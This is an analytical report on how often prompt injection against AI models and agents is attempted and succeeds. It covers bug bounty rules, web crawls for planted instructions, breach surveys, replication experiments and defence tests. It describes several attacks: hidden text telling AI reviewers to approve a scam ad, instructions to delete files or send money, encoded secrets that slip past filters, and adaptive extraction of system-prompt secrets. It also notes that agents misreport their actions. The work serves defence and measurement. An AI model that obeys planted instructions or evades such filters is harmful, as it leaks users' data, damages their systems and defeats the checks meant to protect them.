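Many software companies publish a disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report security flaws and which flaws the company wants to hear about. A bug bounty programme also pays for valid reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. The companies come from lists by the market research firm Gartner, covering model makers, AI applications and developer tools. The data run to August 2025.

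They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% ran bounty programmes, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws at all. The counts for some of these flaws show what companies prefer to accept:

| Issue | Companies that accept it | Companies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
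| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation flaws | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues give prompt injection an acceptance rate of 71%, which is ten of the 14 companies that mention it, but less than 4% of the whole sample. The 250 companies that don't mention it don't necessarily reject it, since many have general policies that could cover it. Cursor's policy did not mention AI flaws, yet the company fixed one and published an advisory. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bounty programmes for other companies, have added the OWASP categories to their reporting forms. A researcher can select prompt injection even if the company's policy doesn't mention it, but can't know in advance whether the company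 will accept the report.

Companies were most willing to accept a report that named a familiar security failure, such as unauthorised access to data, so researchers have a reason to describe an injection by what it achieved. A report that an attacker can read another customer's files is more likely to be accepted than a report that a chatbot follows hidden instructions, even when both describe the same attack. The vendor may then keep that wording in its advisory.

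Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrated impact as a reason for excluding AI flaws, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five, including Meta, objected that the results could not be reproduced. Meta excluded flaws that "cannot consistently be reproduced". That requirement suits ordinary software, where the same input usually causes the same failure, better than it suits prompt injection. An attack that works once in 100 attempts may look unreliable to the person checking the report and still be useful to a criminal who can send thousands of emails.

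Responsibility can also be unclear when a company builds its application on another company's model. Piao and colleagues note that researchers may not know which company to report to, or even which model the application uses. The application developer may blame the model, while the model maker may blame the permissions the developer granted. Piao and colleagues recommend that application companies either forward reports or name their AI suppliers and point researchers to the right policy.

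Most companies that discuss AI flaws began doing so recently. Piao and colleagues found that 70% of the mentions were from 2023 and 2024. There were fewer obvious ways to get earlier discoveries recorded. Piao and colleagues' timeline appears to misdate a note on prompt injection by the software company Asana. It gives March 2020, but Willison only proposed the name in September 2022. Elsewhere, they give June 2020 for what seems to be the same change.

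Piao and colleagues studied the text of policies, not the reports that companies received, so their results show where a finding might fail to become a public record, but not how many have. The 96 companies without a reporting channel may also account for few of the missing records, since the makers of the most widely used models accept reports. For those makers, the wording of the rules matters more than the lack of a channel elsewhere.

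### The large laboratories' rules

In Piao and colleagues' study, OpenAI was among the companies that sent reports of AI problems to a separate channel that paid no reward. It argued that such problems did not suit a bounty programme because they were not standalone flaws it could fix directly. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty that pays for some of them. The programme covers attacks in which third-party text can "reliably hijack" a user's agent, including attacks that steal data. It accepts these reports even if the problem does not meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability.

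Flaws that give users access beyond their permissions belong in OpenAI's older security programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. OpenAI's staff can move reports between that programme and the new one. The new programme excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for particular kinds. OpenAI thus separates jailbreaking from prompt injection, unlike the 2025 OWASP guide.

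Google draws a similar line between vulnerabilities and abuse. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. A vulnerability requires a fix, but an abuse risk may be inherent in a feature that Google wants to keep, so the company tries to limit how the feature is exploited. Google also has a reward programme for AI products. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of qualifying attacks: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

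Both of Google's examples involve serious consequences for someone other than the person testing the product. Google said it excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. This distinction is sensible for deciding what to pay for, but it means that a researcher who shows only that a model follows planted text, without finding a harmful use for it, may not receive a reward.

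Piao and colleagues classed nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, as active supporters of reports of AI flaws in August 2025. Anthropic invited reports on the safety of its Claude models and offered a bounty focused on jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. Microsoft had updated its AI rules more often than any other company in the study and published a separate severity scale for AI flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, was less receptive. It sent reports of AI problems to an unpaid channel and accepted some low risks to keep its product usable, though it later paid a bounty for the attack on its coding agent.

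Broader bounty programmes could uncover more prompt injections without producing more CVE records. OpenAI can pay for an injection through a programme designed partly for problems it does not consider vulnerabilities. Unless it also publishes an advisory, the payment adds no record to the databases that Lambros and Wilson searched.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Vendors have the most useful data and could each publish how many valid prompt injection reports they received, how many led to a CVE and roughly how much testing outsiders did. If 100 valid reports led to five CVEs, reports the vendor never published would explain most of the missing records. If researchers tested a product heavily and found almost nothing, it would be more plausible that defenses explain the low count. Comparing products would also help. If defenses are the explanation, weakly defended products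 should have more recorded flaws than well-defended ones with similar functions, use and disclosure rules.

Researchers could look for injections filed under another name by sampling advisories about disclosure or code execution in LLM applications, then checking the original research to see whether each attack began with an injected instruction. They could start with the 6,142 labelled records whose text Lambros and Wilson have published. But Lambros and Wilson replaced the original CVE numbers with their own, so many records would have to be matched by their wording.

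Comparing prompt injection's rank among advisories with its rank among reports of harm would help to test why it has few records. If attackers rarely use it, it should rank much lower among reports of harm than among advisories. If vendors' publishing habits are the main cause, it should rank low among advisories even for products that researchers have repeatedly broken. The 342 AIAAIC reports are too few and too uncertainly labelled for this comparison, which would need a larger collection of harmful events and evidence of how often attackers try prompt injection.

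## Detection data and surveys: how often attempts are seen

Security companies search for injected instructions in web pages and in the text that passes through their products. Their counts are the most direct evidence of how often people attempt prompt injection, but they include instructions that no model followed or even read. In the most detailed published count, about eight web pages per million contained such an instruction, and the sites' own operators had written most of them. Surveys of organisations cover successful attacks instead. In IBM's 2025 survey of organisations that had suffered a data breach, about 2% named prompt injection, though some of the others may have experienced it without knowing.

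### Planted instructions on the web

In April 2026, Google described a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Google first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the surrounding document, and people checked the results. These further steps were needed because most phrase matches came from harmless text, such as research papers and articles on the subject.

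Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also did not say whether it counted instructions, pages or sites, or whether it adjusted for snapshot size. The unit matters because a single site can repeat an instruction on thousands of pages.

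For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) processed about half of the same archive's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). A search for 3,963 phrases produced 27,860 matches. They reviewed these, partly in groups of similar passages, and confirmed 12,075 as instructions meant for an AI system. The instructions were on 9,676 pages (about one page in 124,000) across only 285 hosts.

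The paper's abstract gives a higher total of 15,300 instructions. About 3,300 of those came from two other search services, from which the team retrieved only results that matched a phrase, so they help show what injections look like but not how common injections are.

Site operators were responsible for 81% of the confirmed instructions in Common Crawl. More than half of these were in HTTP headers, which a browser receives but does not normally display. An operator can be an attacker, for instance by running a scam shop that targets shopping agents. Only 220 instructions were in comments and similar posts, where a stranger might plant text on somebody else's site. Another 2,124 were in material that third parties had published on a platform, such as job advertisements.

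Both searches would miss an attack with unusual wording, such as the EchoLeak email. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private email, so a criminal could attack one company's assistant by email without affecting either count.

The counts do not measure exposures either, because a planted instruction has no effect until an AI system reads the page. An agent that opened pages at random would encounter one about every 124,000 pages. But real agents visit some sites far more than others, so one instruction in a popular shop's reviews might reach more agents than thousands of instructions on personal websites.

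### What the instructions try to do

Much of what Google found had aims other than theft. Some site owners played jokes, such as making an assistant change its tone, and others asked for extra context in AI summaries. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some sites tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it gives was a site owner's experiment. Several other sites contained instructions meant to make an assistant delete the files on a user's computer, but Google thought the example it examined was unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

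Khodayari and colleagues found a similar mixture in their full set of 15,387 instructions. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was an AI bot, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most widespread wording, found on 2,722 pages, was an instruction to return random numbers. In their tests, models obeyed at most 8% of planted instructions.

An instruction that keeps agents away can still be prompt injection, since it may stop a user's assistant from doing what the user asked. But it is weak evidence of crime, and a count that combines it with attempted theft is a poor measure of the danger to users.

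Palo Alto Networks, a security company, drew a more alarming conclusion from its own monitoring. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 post by the company's research team, describes twelve cases and rates their severity:

| Rating | Cases | What the instructions tried to make an AI system do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | Delete a database; delete files and crash a computer; reveal a company's contact data |
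| High | 5 | Promote a fake betting site; buy a subscription; make a donation; buy running shoes; send $5,000 to the attacker |
| Medium | 2 | Rate a job candidate as extremely qualified; write only praise for a spa |
| Low | 2 | Produce irrelevant text; print one word five million times |

These ratings reflect the harm an instruction would do if it worked, not its chance of working. One of the three critical cases seems to be an attempt to stop AI systems from copying a site's content. The most common aim across all of Unit 42's detections was producing irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 did not publish the total number of detections.

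Unit 42 describes another case separately from the twelve, a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that it reported in December 2025. The page had a fake discount, invented customer comments and hidden text telling any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. It contained 24 versions of the attack, including invisible text, encoded text and instructions in several languages, so that one might work if a filter caught the others.

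This is better evidence of criminal interest than a joke on a personal website, because the seller stood to make money and had put considerable work into the attack. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an advertisement checker in actual use.

Unit 42 concluded that indirect injection was "being actively weaponized", whereas Google mostly saw experiments and pranks. They differ partly over how to judge an instruction, since a crude order to delete files is very serious by its intended effect but much less so by its chance of success. The security company Forcepoint ran its own search, and according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither it nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did take shared wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools, but that inference is uncertain because site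 owners also copy harmless instructions from one another. Khodayari and colleagues found one harmless instruction, a request for random numbers, on 373 hosts.

Google, like Pustozerova and colleagues, explains the low sophistication of the attempts by what attackers stand to gain for their effort. It says that indirect injection used to be difficult and that AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions even when an injection succeeded. It expects more attempts as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

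### Detections in prompts

The security company Check Point looks for attacks in prompts instead of web pages. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of observed prompts in May. The company took this as a sign that indirect injection was increasing, because long payloads are more typical of attacks through outside content and attacks on agents. Length is only indirect evidence, since a user can also paste a long attack into a chatbot.

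Check Point does not say in its public summary whose prompts it observed, how many there were or how often its detector was wrong. The sample could include prompts from companies testing their own defences. Check Point also reports that "high-risk prompts" doubled from 2% to 4% in a year, which is easy to confuse with the previous figure. These prompts might leak an organisation's sensitive data, for example when an employee pastes a confidential document into a chatbot, and need not involve an attacker.

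A rate of 1% is more than a thousand times the share of web pages on which Khodayari and colleagues confirmed an injection. Part of the gap could arise because prompts include direct attacks typed by users, and because an agent may send the same infected page to its model many times during one task. False alarms could also explain part of it.

### Why most alarms can be false

When attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. In 100,000 prompts:

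- 100 contain an attack, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 999 of them.

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, come from actual attacks. If the company counted every alarm as an attack, it would report an attack rate of 1.1% of prompts, 11 times the true figure.

For any detector, let p be the share of prompts with an attack, r the share of attacks it catches and f the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flags. Then:

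**share of alarms that are right = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)**

The true rate of attacks can be worked out from the share of prompts that the detector flags:

**p = (share flagged − f) ÷ (r − f)**

Suppose a detector catches 90% of injection attempts and flags 1% of all prompts. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, the true rate of attempts is about 1%. If it wrongly flags 0.5%, the true rate is about 0.6%, and if it wrongly flags 1%, the true rate is zero because every detection is a false alarm. Check Point's figure for May is therefore hard to interpret without the detector's error rate.

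False alarms are less likely to explain the rise since March. If detections also rose fivefold as a share of prompts, they made up about 0.2% in March, so the detector cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 0.2% of harmless prompts that month. At the same error rate in May, at least four-fifths of the detections would have been real attacks. But the error rate may have changed if Check Point updated the detector or customers began to send different material, such as long documents about computer security. The company could find out by having people check a random sample of alarms from each month.

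Web searches have the same problem. The phrases that Khodayari and colleagues searched for matched 20,350 pages, but just over half of those contained no injection. The share of false matches was this high, even though the search wrongly matched only about nine pages per million, because real injections were just as rare.

### Surveys of breached organisations

A survey can cover attacks that never reached the news or a vulnerability database. Each year the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews organisations that have had a data breach, and IBM publishes the results. Unlike OWASP's vote, this survey is based on actual incidents.

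In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 13% of organisations reported a breach that resulted from a security incident involving an AI model or application. They named the following types:

| Type of incident | Share of organisations with an AI security incident |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise, including apps, APIs and plug-ins | 30% |
| Model inversion (reconstructing private training data from a model's output) | 24% |
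| Model evasion (manipulating a model's input to make it misbehave) | 21% |
| Prompt injection | 17% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) | 15% |

The 17% is a share of the organisations that had an AI incident. Those organisations make up 13% of the total, so about 2% of all the breached organisations named prompt injection. Organisations could choose more than one type of incident, and the five percentages add up to 107%, so the 17% is not strictly a share of incidents.

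The types also overlap. IBM's description of model evasion fits prompt injection, and an injection that arrived through a compromised plug-in could count as a supply chain problem. IBM printed the full question for some charts, but for this one it stated only who answered and that they could choose several types. Two organisations with the same experience could therefore have given different answers.

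The 17% probably represents a small number of organisations. The 2026 survey covered 602, and in a survey of that size, 13% is 78 organisations and 17% of those is about 13. Even if the 78 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, so the results can't establish whether prompt injection was more common than data poisoning.

The share of breaches involving AI systems rose to 21% in 2026, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by a US law firm. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average cost of a prompt injection incident at $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches, but does not give its frequency. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) lists the most common causes of AI breaches as compromised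 APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). If prompt injection was on the same list of causes, it caused at most 27% of AI breaches and affected at most about 6% of all breached organisations.

SecureWorld concludes from these causes that attacks on AI mostly exploit ordinary security problems. That may be right, but after an attack on the email assistant, one respondent might blame the injected message and another the assistant's unrestricted access to the mail server.

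The survey also can't show how common prompt injection is among organisations in general, because every organisation in it had suffered a data breach. It leaves out failed attempts, as well as successful injections that caused harm other than a data breach, such as the transfer from Grok's cryptocurrency wallet.

### What respondents can know

An organisation can report a prompt injection only if somebody has traced the breach to the text the model read, and the attacker may have changed or deleted that text since. Organisations in the 2026 survey took an average of 183 days to identify a breach, according to SecureWorld.

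Many organisations do not discover their breaches themselves. In the 2025 survey, security teams and their tools found 50% of breaches, attackers disclosed 19%, and other outsiders found the rest. An outsider may notice stolen data for sale without knowing how the thief got it. FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* reports that Ponemon spoke to more than 3,500 security and business leaders for the 2026 edition. A senior executive among them may also know what a breach cost without knowing how it began.

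Mistaken reports can also inflate the figure. If an agent deletes a database by accident, its owner may suspect prompt injection, especially after reading about it. Such errors matter a great deal when only a dozen or so organisations report the attack.

A survey company can ask about suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones. This would include injections that nobody could prove, but also false alarms and accidents. The larger total would also suit a company that sells protection against the attack. In IBM's 2025 survey, 13% of breached organisations said their breach involved an AI security incident, and another 8% were unsure. Counting the unsure group as suspected cases would have raised the total to 21%, as large an increase as the one IBM reported the following year. Surveys that combine confirmed and suspected incidents are therefore not comparable with those that count only confirmed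 ones, unless they publish the two numbers separately.

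## Controlled experiments: how often an injection succeeds

Counts of injection attempts don't show how many succeed. Researchers can measure the success rate by attacking a model themselves, because they then know how many attempts were made. For models released or tested in 2026, published success rates range from zero to nearly 80%. The rate depends on the model and on whether the attacker can change the attack and try again after a failure.

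### Rebuilding incidents with a matched control

Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents from their catalogue offline to test whether the reported cause produces the harm. Each replication has an incident condition, which contains the hazard reported as the cause, and a matched control that lacks only that hazard. For a prompt injection, the hazard is the attacker's text, which the control replaces with neutral text of the same length. An agent does the same ordinary task in both conditions. A program then checks the files, sent mail and account balances for harm, because agents often misreport what they did.

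The effect of the hazard on a given model is the difference between two probabilities:

**effect = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard absent)**

Agents caused almost no harm in the control sessions, which had no injection, so nearly all the harm in the sessions with an injection comes from the injection itself. If an agent had instead leaked data in 30% of sessions with an injected email and in 10% of sessions without one, the injection would account for only 20 of the 30 percentage points.

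The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models three times in each condition. The table gives the share of incident sessions that ended in harm. In the controls, the rate of harm was at most 1% in every row.

| Model | Untrusted instruction (43 replications) | Malicious component (13) | All with an attacker (60) | No attacker (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% | 13% | 26% |
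| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 49% | 16% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 73% | 26% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% | 32% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 67% | 37% | 29% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that replications without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injections on all five models. The gap is wide for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never caused harm by following an injected instruction in 138 sessions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash it is one percentage point, which is too small to mean much. The comparison also depends on counting malicious components separately from prompt injections. All attacks combined caused more harm than the replications without an attacker on three of the five models.

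Some of those components don't rely on hidden instructions. In one replication, a mail server secretly adds a recipient to each message, so the agent causes harm simply by using the server. The rates of 49% to 73% are therefore weak evidence of how readily models obey planted text.

None of these percentages estimates the success rate against agents in general use. The team chose incidents to represent every combination of setting and cause in its catalogue, so a rare type of attack can count as much as a common one. The agents also ran in a simple test program. Wang and colleagues tested two real products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, but only on replications of destructive actions.

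### Why the best-known exploits mostly failed

Twelve of the replications rebuild injection exploits, including EchoLeak, that researchers had demonstrated on workplace assistants. Only two of their 180 sessions in the main runs caused harm, and both must have come from the same replication, because the other 11 caused none. Almost all the harm from untrusted instructions therefore came from the remaining 31 replications, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash's harm rate was probably over a third.

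Better models only partly explain the low harm rate. In 58 of the 166 sessions with usable logs, the injected text never reached the model. Excluding those sessions would raise the harm rate only to about 2%, but other replications lacked a detail the attack depended on. In four of the exploits, the real product automatically loads an image in the agent's reply, which sends the data to the attacker. The public reports had not mentioned this, so the first versions of the replications did not include it.

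Wang and colleagues then reran all 51 replications, of every kind, that had caused no harm with the five models. Older or weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, reproduced the reported harm in 23 of them with the setup unchanged. Another 16 did so after the team gave the agent more turns, restored a missing product detail or removed something the report did not support. The paper's headline success rate of 89% includes these 39 replications. In the main runs, 57 of 108 replications (53%) reproduced the harm.

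Eight of the 12 workplace exploits were run again in this second phase. GPT-4.1-mini carried out five of them, while each of the five newer models carried out between zero and four. Newer models seem to resist published attacks better, but the first result overstated the difference. Neither EchoLeak nor an attack on GitHub's tool server worked on any model.

Changing a replication until it works could bias the results towards success. To guard against this, the team made the same changes to the controls. In each of five of the repaired replications, GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in at least five of ten sessions, while no harm occurred in 100 control sessions.

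A failed replication also sets only a loose upper limit on an attack's success rate. If the attack fails in all 15 sessions, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is still about 20%. With 30 failures in 30 sessions, it is still 11%.

### Repeated attempts

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

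**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At a success rate of 1%, an attacker needs 69 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success. A defence that cuts the rate to 0.1% increases the number of attempts needed about tenfold.

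In practice, repeated attempts are seldom independent. Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 in its system card, the report that accompanies a new model. VentureBeat reports that when the model was operating a computer without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, at least one had succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200.

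One likely reason is that some test scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works on one product in ten and never on the other nine. A single attempt on a random product has a 10% chance of success, and repeating it 100 times on the same product doesn't raise that chance. If each attempt instead had a 10% chance of working on any product, at least one of 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The formula therefore overestimates the chance of success when someone applies an average rate to targets that differ. It also does so if the defender notices the early failed attempts and blocks the sender.

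The formula can be wrong in the other direction if the attacker learns from failures. If the first 100 attempts all fail, a researcher might estimate p as close to zero, although the attacker may be using the replies to find a method that works. Published success rates are therefore more informative for "adaptive" attacks, in which the attacker changes the text in response to earlier results, than for a fixed list of attempts.

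### What the model makers report

Anthropic's more recent models have done better. According to the consultancy Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, adaptive injections in coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against that model, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

The 0.41% could be the share of all attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded. If it is the share of attempts, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios, a persistent attacker would almost always fail. Either way, the rate is a fivefold improvement over Opus 4.8.

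Other tests of the same model show less uniform improvement. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But Anthropic judged Mythos 5 broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview across its tests of attacks on agents. In September 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

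A success rate also applies only to the safeguards tested. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing Anthropic's November system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that the two newest models are one underlying model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. In the Opus 4.6 results, safeguards cut the success rate after 200 attempts by about 21 percentage points.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attacker typed into the chat, but attacks succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A low overall attack success rate could therefore hide a weakness to indirect injection if most of the test cases were direct.

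These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because they use different tests, attackers and numbers of attempts. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 included injection benchmarks but didn't separate the results by type of agent, whereas Anthropic had separated its results. A perfect score also doesn't prove safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies to injection tests.

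### Seven coding and agent tools

Model makers mostly test models rather than the whole products people use. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports November 2025 tests of seven products that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol: Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Langflow.

Huang and colleagues connected each product to their own malicious tool server and gave it a harmless task, such as adding two numbers. The tools' descriptions contained instructions meant to make the model read confidential files, record the user's activity, present a disguised link, or download and run a script. They rated a product unsafe if the attack finished undetected, partly safe if there were warnings or limits, and safe if the product prevented the attack.

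Cursor was vulnerable to all four attacks. It asked for the user's approval before reading the files but did not warn of the risk. Cline also ran the remote script but refused to read the files. Claude Desktop refused to read the files or create the link, but its logging tool remained available if a user asked for it. For Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Langflow, access to sensitive files depended on the permissions the user had configured.

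Much of the protection came from the models' refusals. None of the products systematically scanned tool descriptions before accepting them. A product that relies on refusals may become less safe when its user switches to another model.

The ratings can't be converted into success rates, because the published procedure does not include repeated trials. The attack texts were also fixed in advance. Cursor used several models under its default setting, while most of the other products used a single named model. The test therefore can't separate weaknesses in Cursor from those in the models behind it. All seven products have had a year of updates since the test.

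### Defences against an attacker who adapts

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested how long common defences withstand a persistent attacker. The researchers gave a chatbot a system prompt containing three secrets. A second AI system tried to extract them by sending the chatbot messages, so this was direct injection. Each round, it sent ten messages, kept the five most successful and rewrote them, while also trying new approaches.

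Both sides used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. The researchers stopped a test after 500 rounds or when a reply scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Each secret was worth 0.3, so a reply containing all three was enough to end the test.

| Defence | Approximate number of attacks before a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages with fixed rules and an AI classifier | 390 |
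| Telling the model never to reveal credentials | 490 |
| Putting the user's text inside tags that mark it as data | 840 |
| Telling the model that the system prompt outranks the user | 2,470 |
| Putting security rules at both ends of the prompt | 2,770 |
| Blocking replies that contain text from the system prompt | Not reached in three runs of 5,000 |
| All of these together | Not reached in three runs of 5,000 |

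Against each defence that failed, the attacker made almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly obtained the secrets. None of these five defences scored above 0.7 in the first 25 rounds. A shorter test would have made them look much stronger, so every published rate should include the number of attempts. The order of the five is less certain, because a single lucky message could have ended a campaign early.

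Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke, and that only the output filter held. However, combining all the defences except the filter reduced the damage considerably, though it didn't prevent every leak. In that test, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none of the replies contained a complete secret in plain form, since that would have scored 0.3 and the highest score was 0.1.

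The filter's perfect record against 15,000 attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. The filter searched each reply for passages of the system prompt, and the scoring program searched for the secrets in much the same way. A reply containing an encoded secret could therefore pass the filter and still be counted as a failed attack. Guan used encoding to get credentials past GitHub's secret scanner in his attack on Copilot Agent. Swept AI, where most of the researchers work, also sells tools for verifying such defences, and the paper recommends them.

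Newer models can also reveal the secrets. With default safety settings and no added defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within 100 attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed all three, but its highest score came only after about 3,000 attacks. Each model attacked itself, so some of the difference could reflect skill at attacking.

Wang and colleagues tested defences as well, using 62 of their replications. For 25 of these they wrote an adaptive variant that pursued the same harm in a form the defence might not recognise. Adding up their results for the five models gives:

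| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions with adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls, such as lists of permitted actions | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by the user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The two columns don't cover exactly the same cases, because these replications include accidents as well as injections and not all of them have adaptive variants. The rise for checks on tool calls is still large. Many of those checks recognised a harmful action by its form. In one replication, a program scanned outgoing messages for account balances, and the adaptive variant asked for the balances as an attachment, which the program did not examine.

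Confirmation would probably be less effective in an office than in this table, because the simulated user never grew tired and approved only actions that the task required. Four of the five models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without any defence, but GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share (7 of 27, compared with 94 of 234).

### What the benchmarks leave out

Researchers often compare agents and defences on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tests. The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, and the FIDES agent stopped every attack on it. Kumar and colleagues explain that AgentDojo's programs check what the agent changed in a simulated workplace or bank, so an attack does not count as successful if the agent only says it will comply.

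InjecAgent is larger, with 1,054 cases, but they come from pairing each of 17 tools that a user might call with each of 62 attacks. In every case, the attack arrives in the result of a tool call. Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with the 12 kinds of system in their Agent Incident Registry and found that they covered three: enterprise assistants and browser agents, with 434 cases each, and coding agents, with 186.

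That result depends on how they matched InjecAgent's tools to real products. They chose not to count the test program, which is a generic agent framework, another of the 12 kinds. Counting it would still have left no cases for memory stores, plug-ins or systems of several agents. An injection can persist or spread in such systems, so a good score on InjecAgent is weak evidence that they resist injection.

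All of InjecAgent's cases have an attacker, so its score does not cover failures like the 92 in the registry that had none. The benchmark was built to test injection, so this is a flaw only if someone treats the score as a measure of an agent's overall safety. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 40 agent safety benchmarks, most of which also tested risks from outside the agent. A developer who chose defences by such scores could stop every planted instruction and still release an agent that deletes the wrong database.

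Adding accidents to a benchmark would require different tests, such as ones with a misleading file path or overly broad permissions. Kumar and colleagues recommend using the registry to find missing types of failure, not to decide how important each type is relative to the others.

### From a success rate to a number of attacks

If the rates of 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5 are per attempt, switching to Fable 5 would cut successful attacks by about 80%, provided that attackers tried equally often. Attackers would cancel the improvement by making about five times as many attempts, which is easy with automated email.

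The relevant rate is also an average over the systems that attackers reach. In a hypothetical example, 90% of attempts target a new model that fails 0.5% of the time, and 10% target an old one that fails 30% of the time. The overall success rate is 3.45%, and the old model accounts for 87% of the successes. Testing only the new model would miss most of the successful attacks. The gap between the new model's rate and the overall rate would be even larger if attackers looked for weak targets.

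Successful injections in the laboratory can't be counted as harm, because the test data are synthetic. In real use, a stolen document might be worthless, or a bank might reverse the payment. The harm could also be greater than the experiment suggests, because a test usually stops when the attacker reaches one goal, while a real intruder could continue to other accounts.

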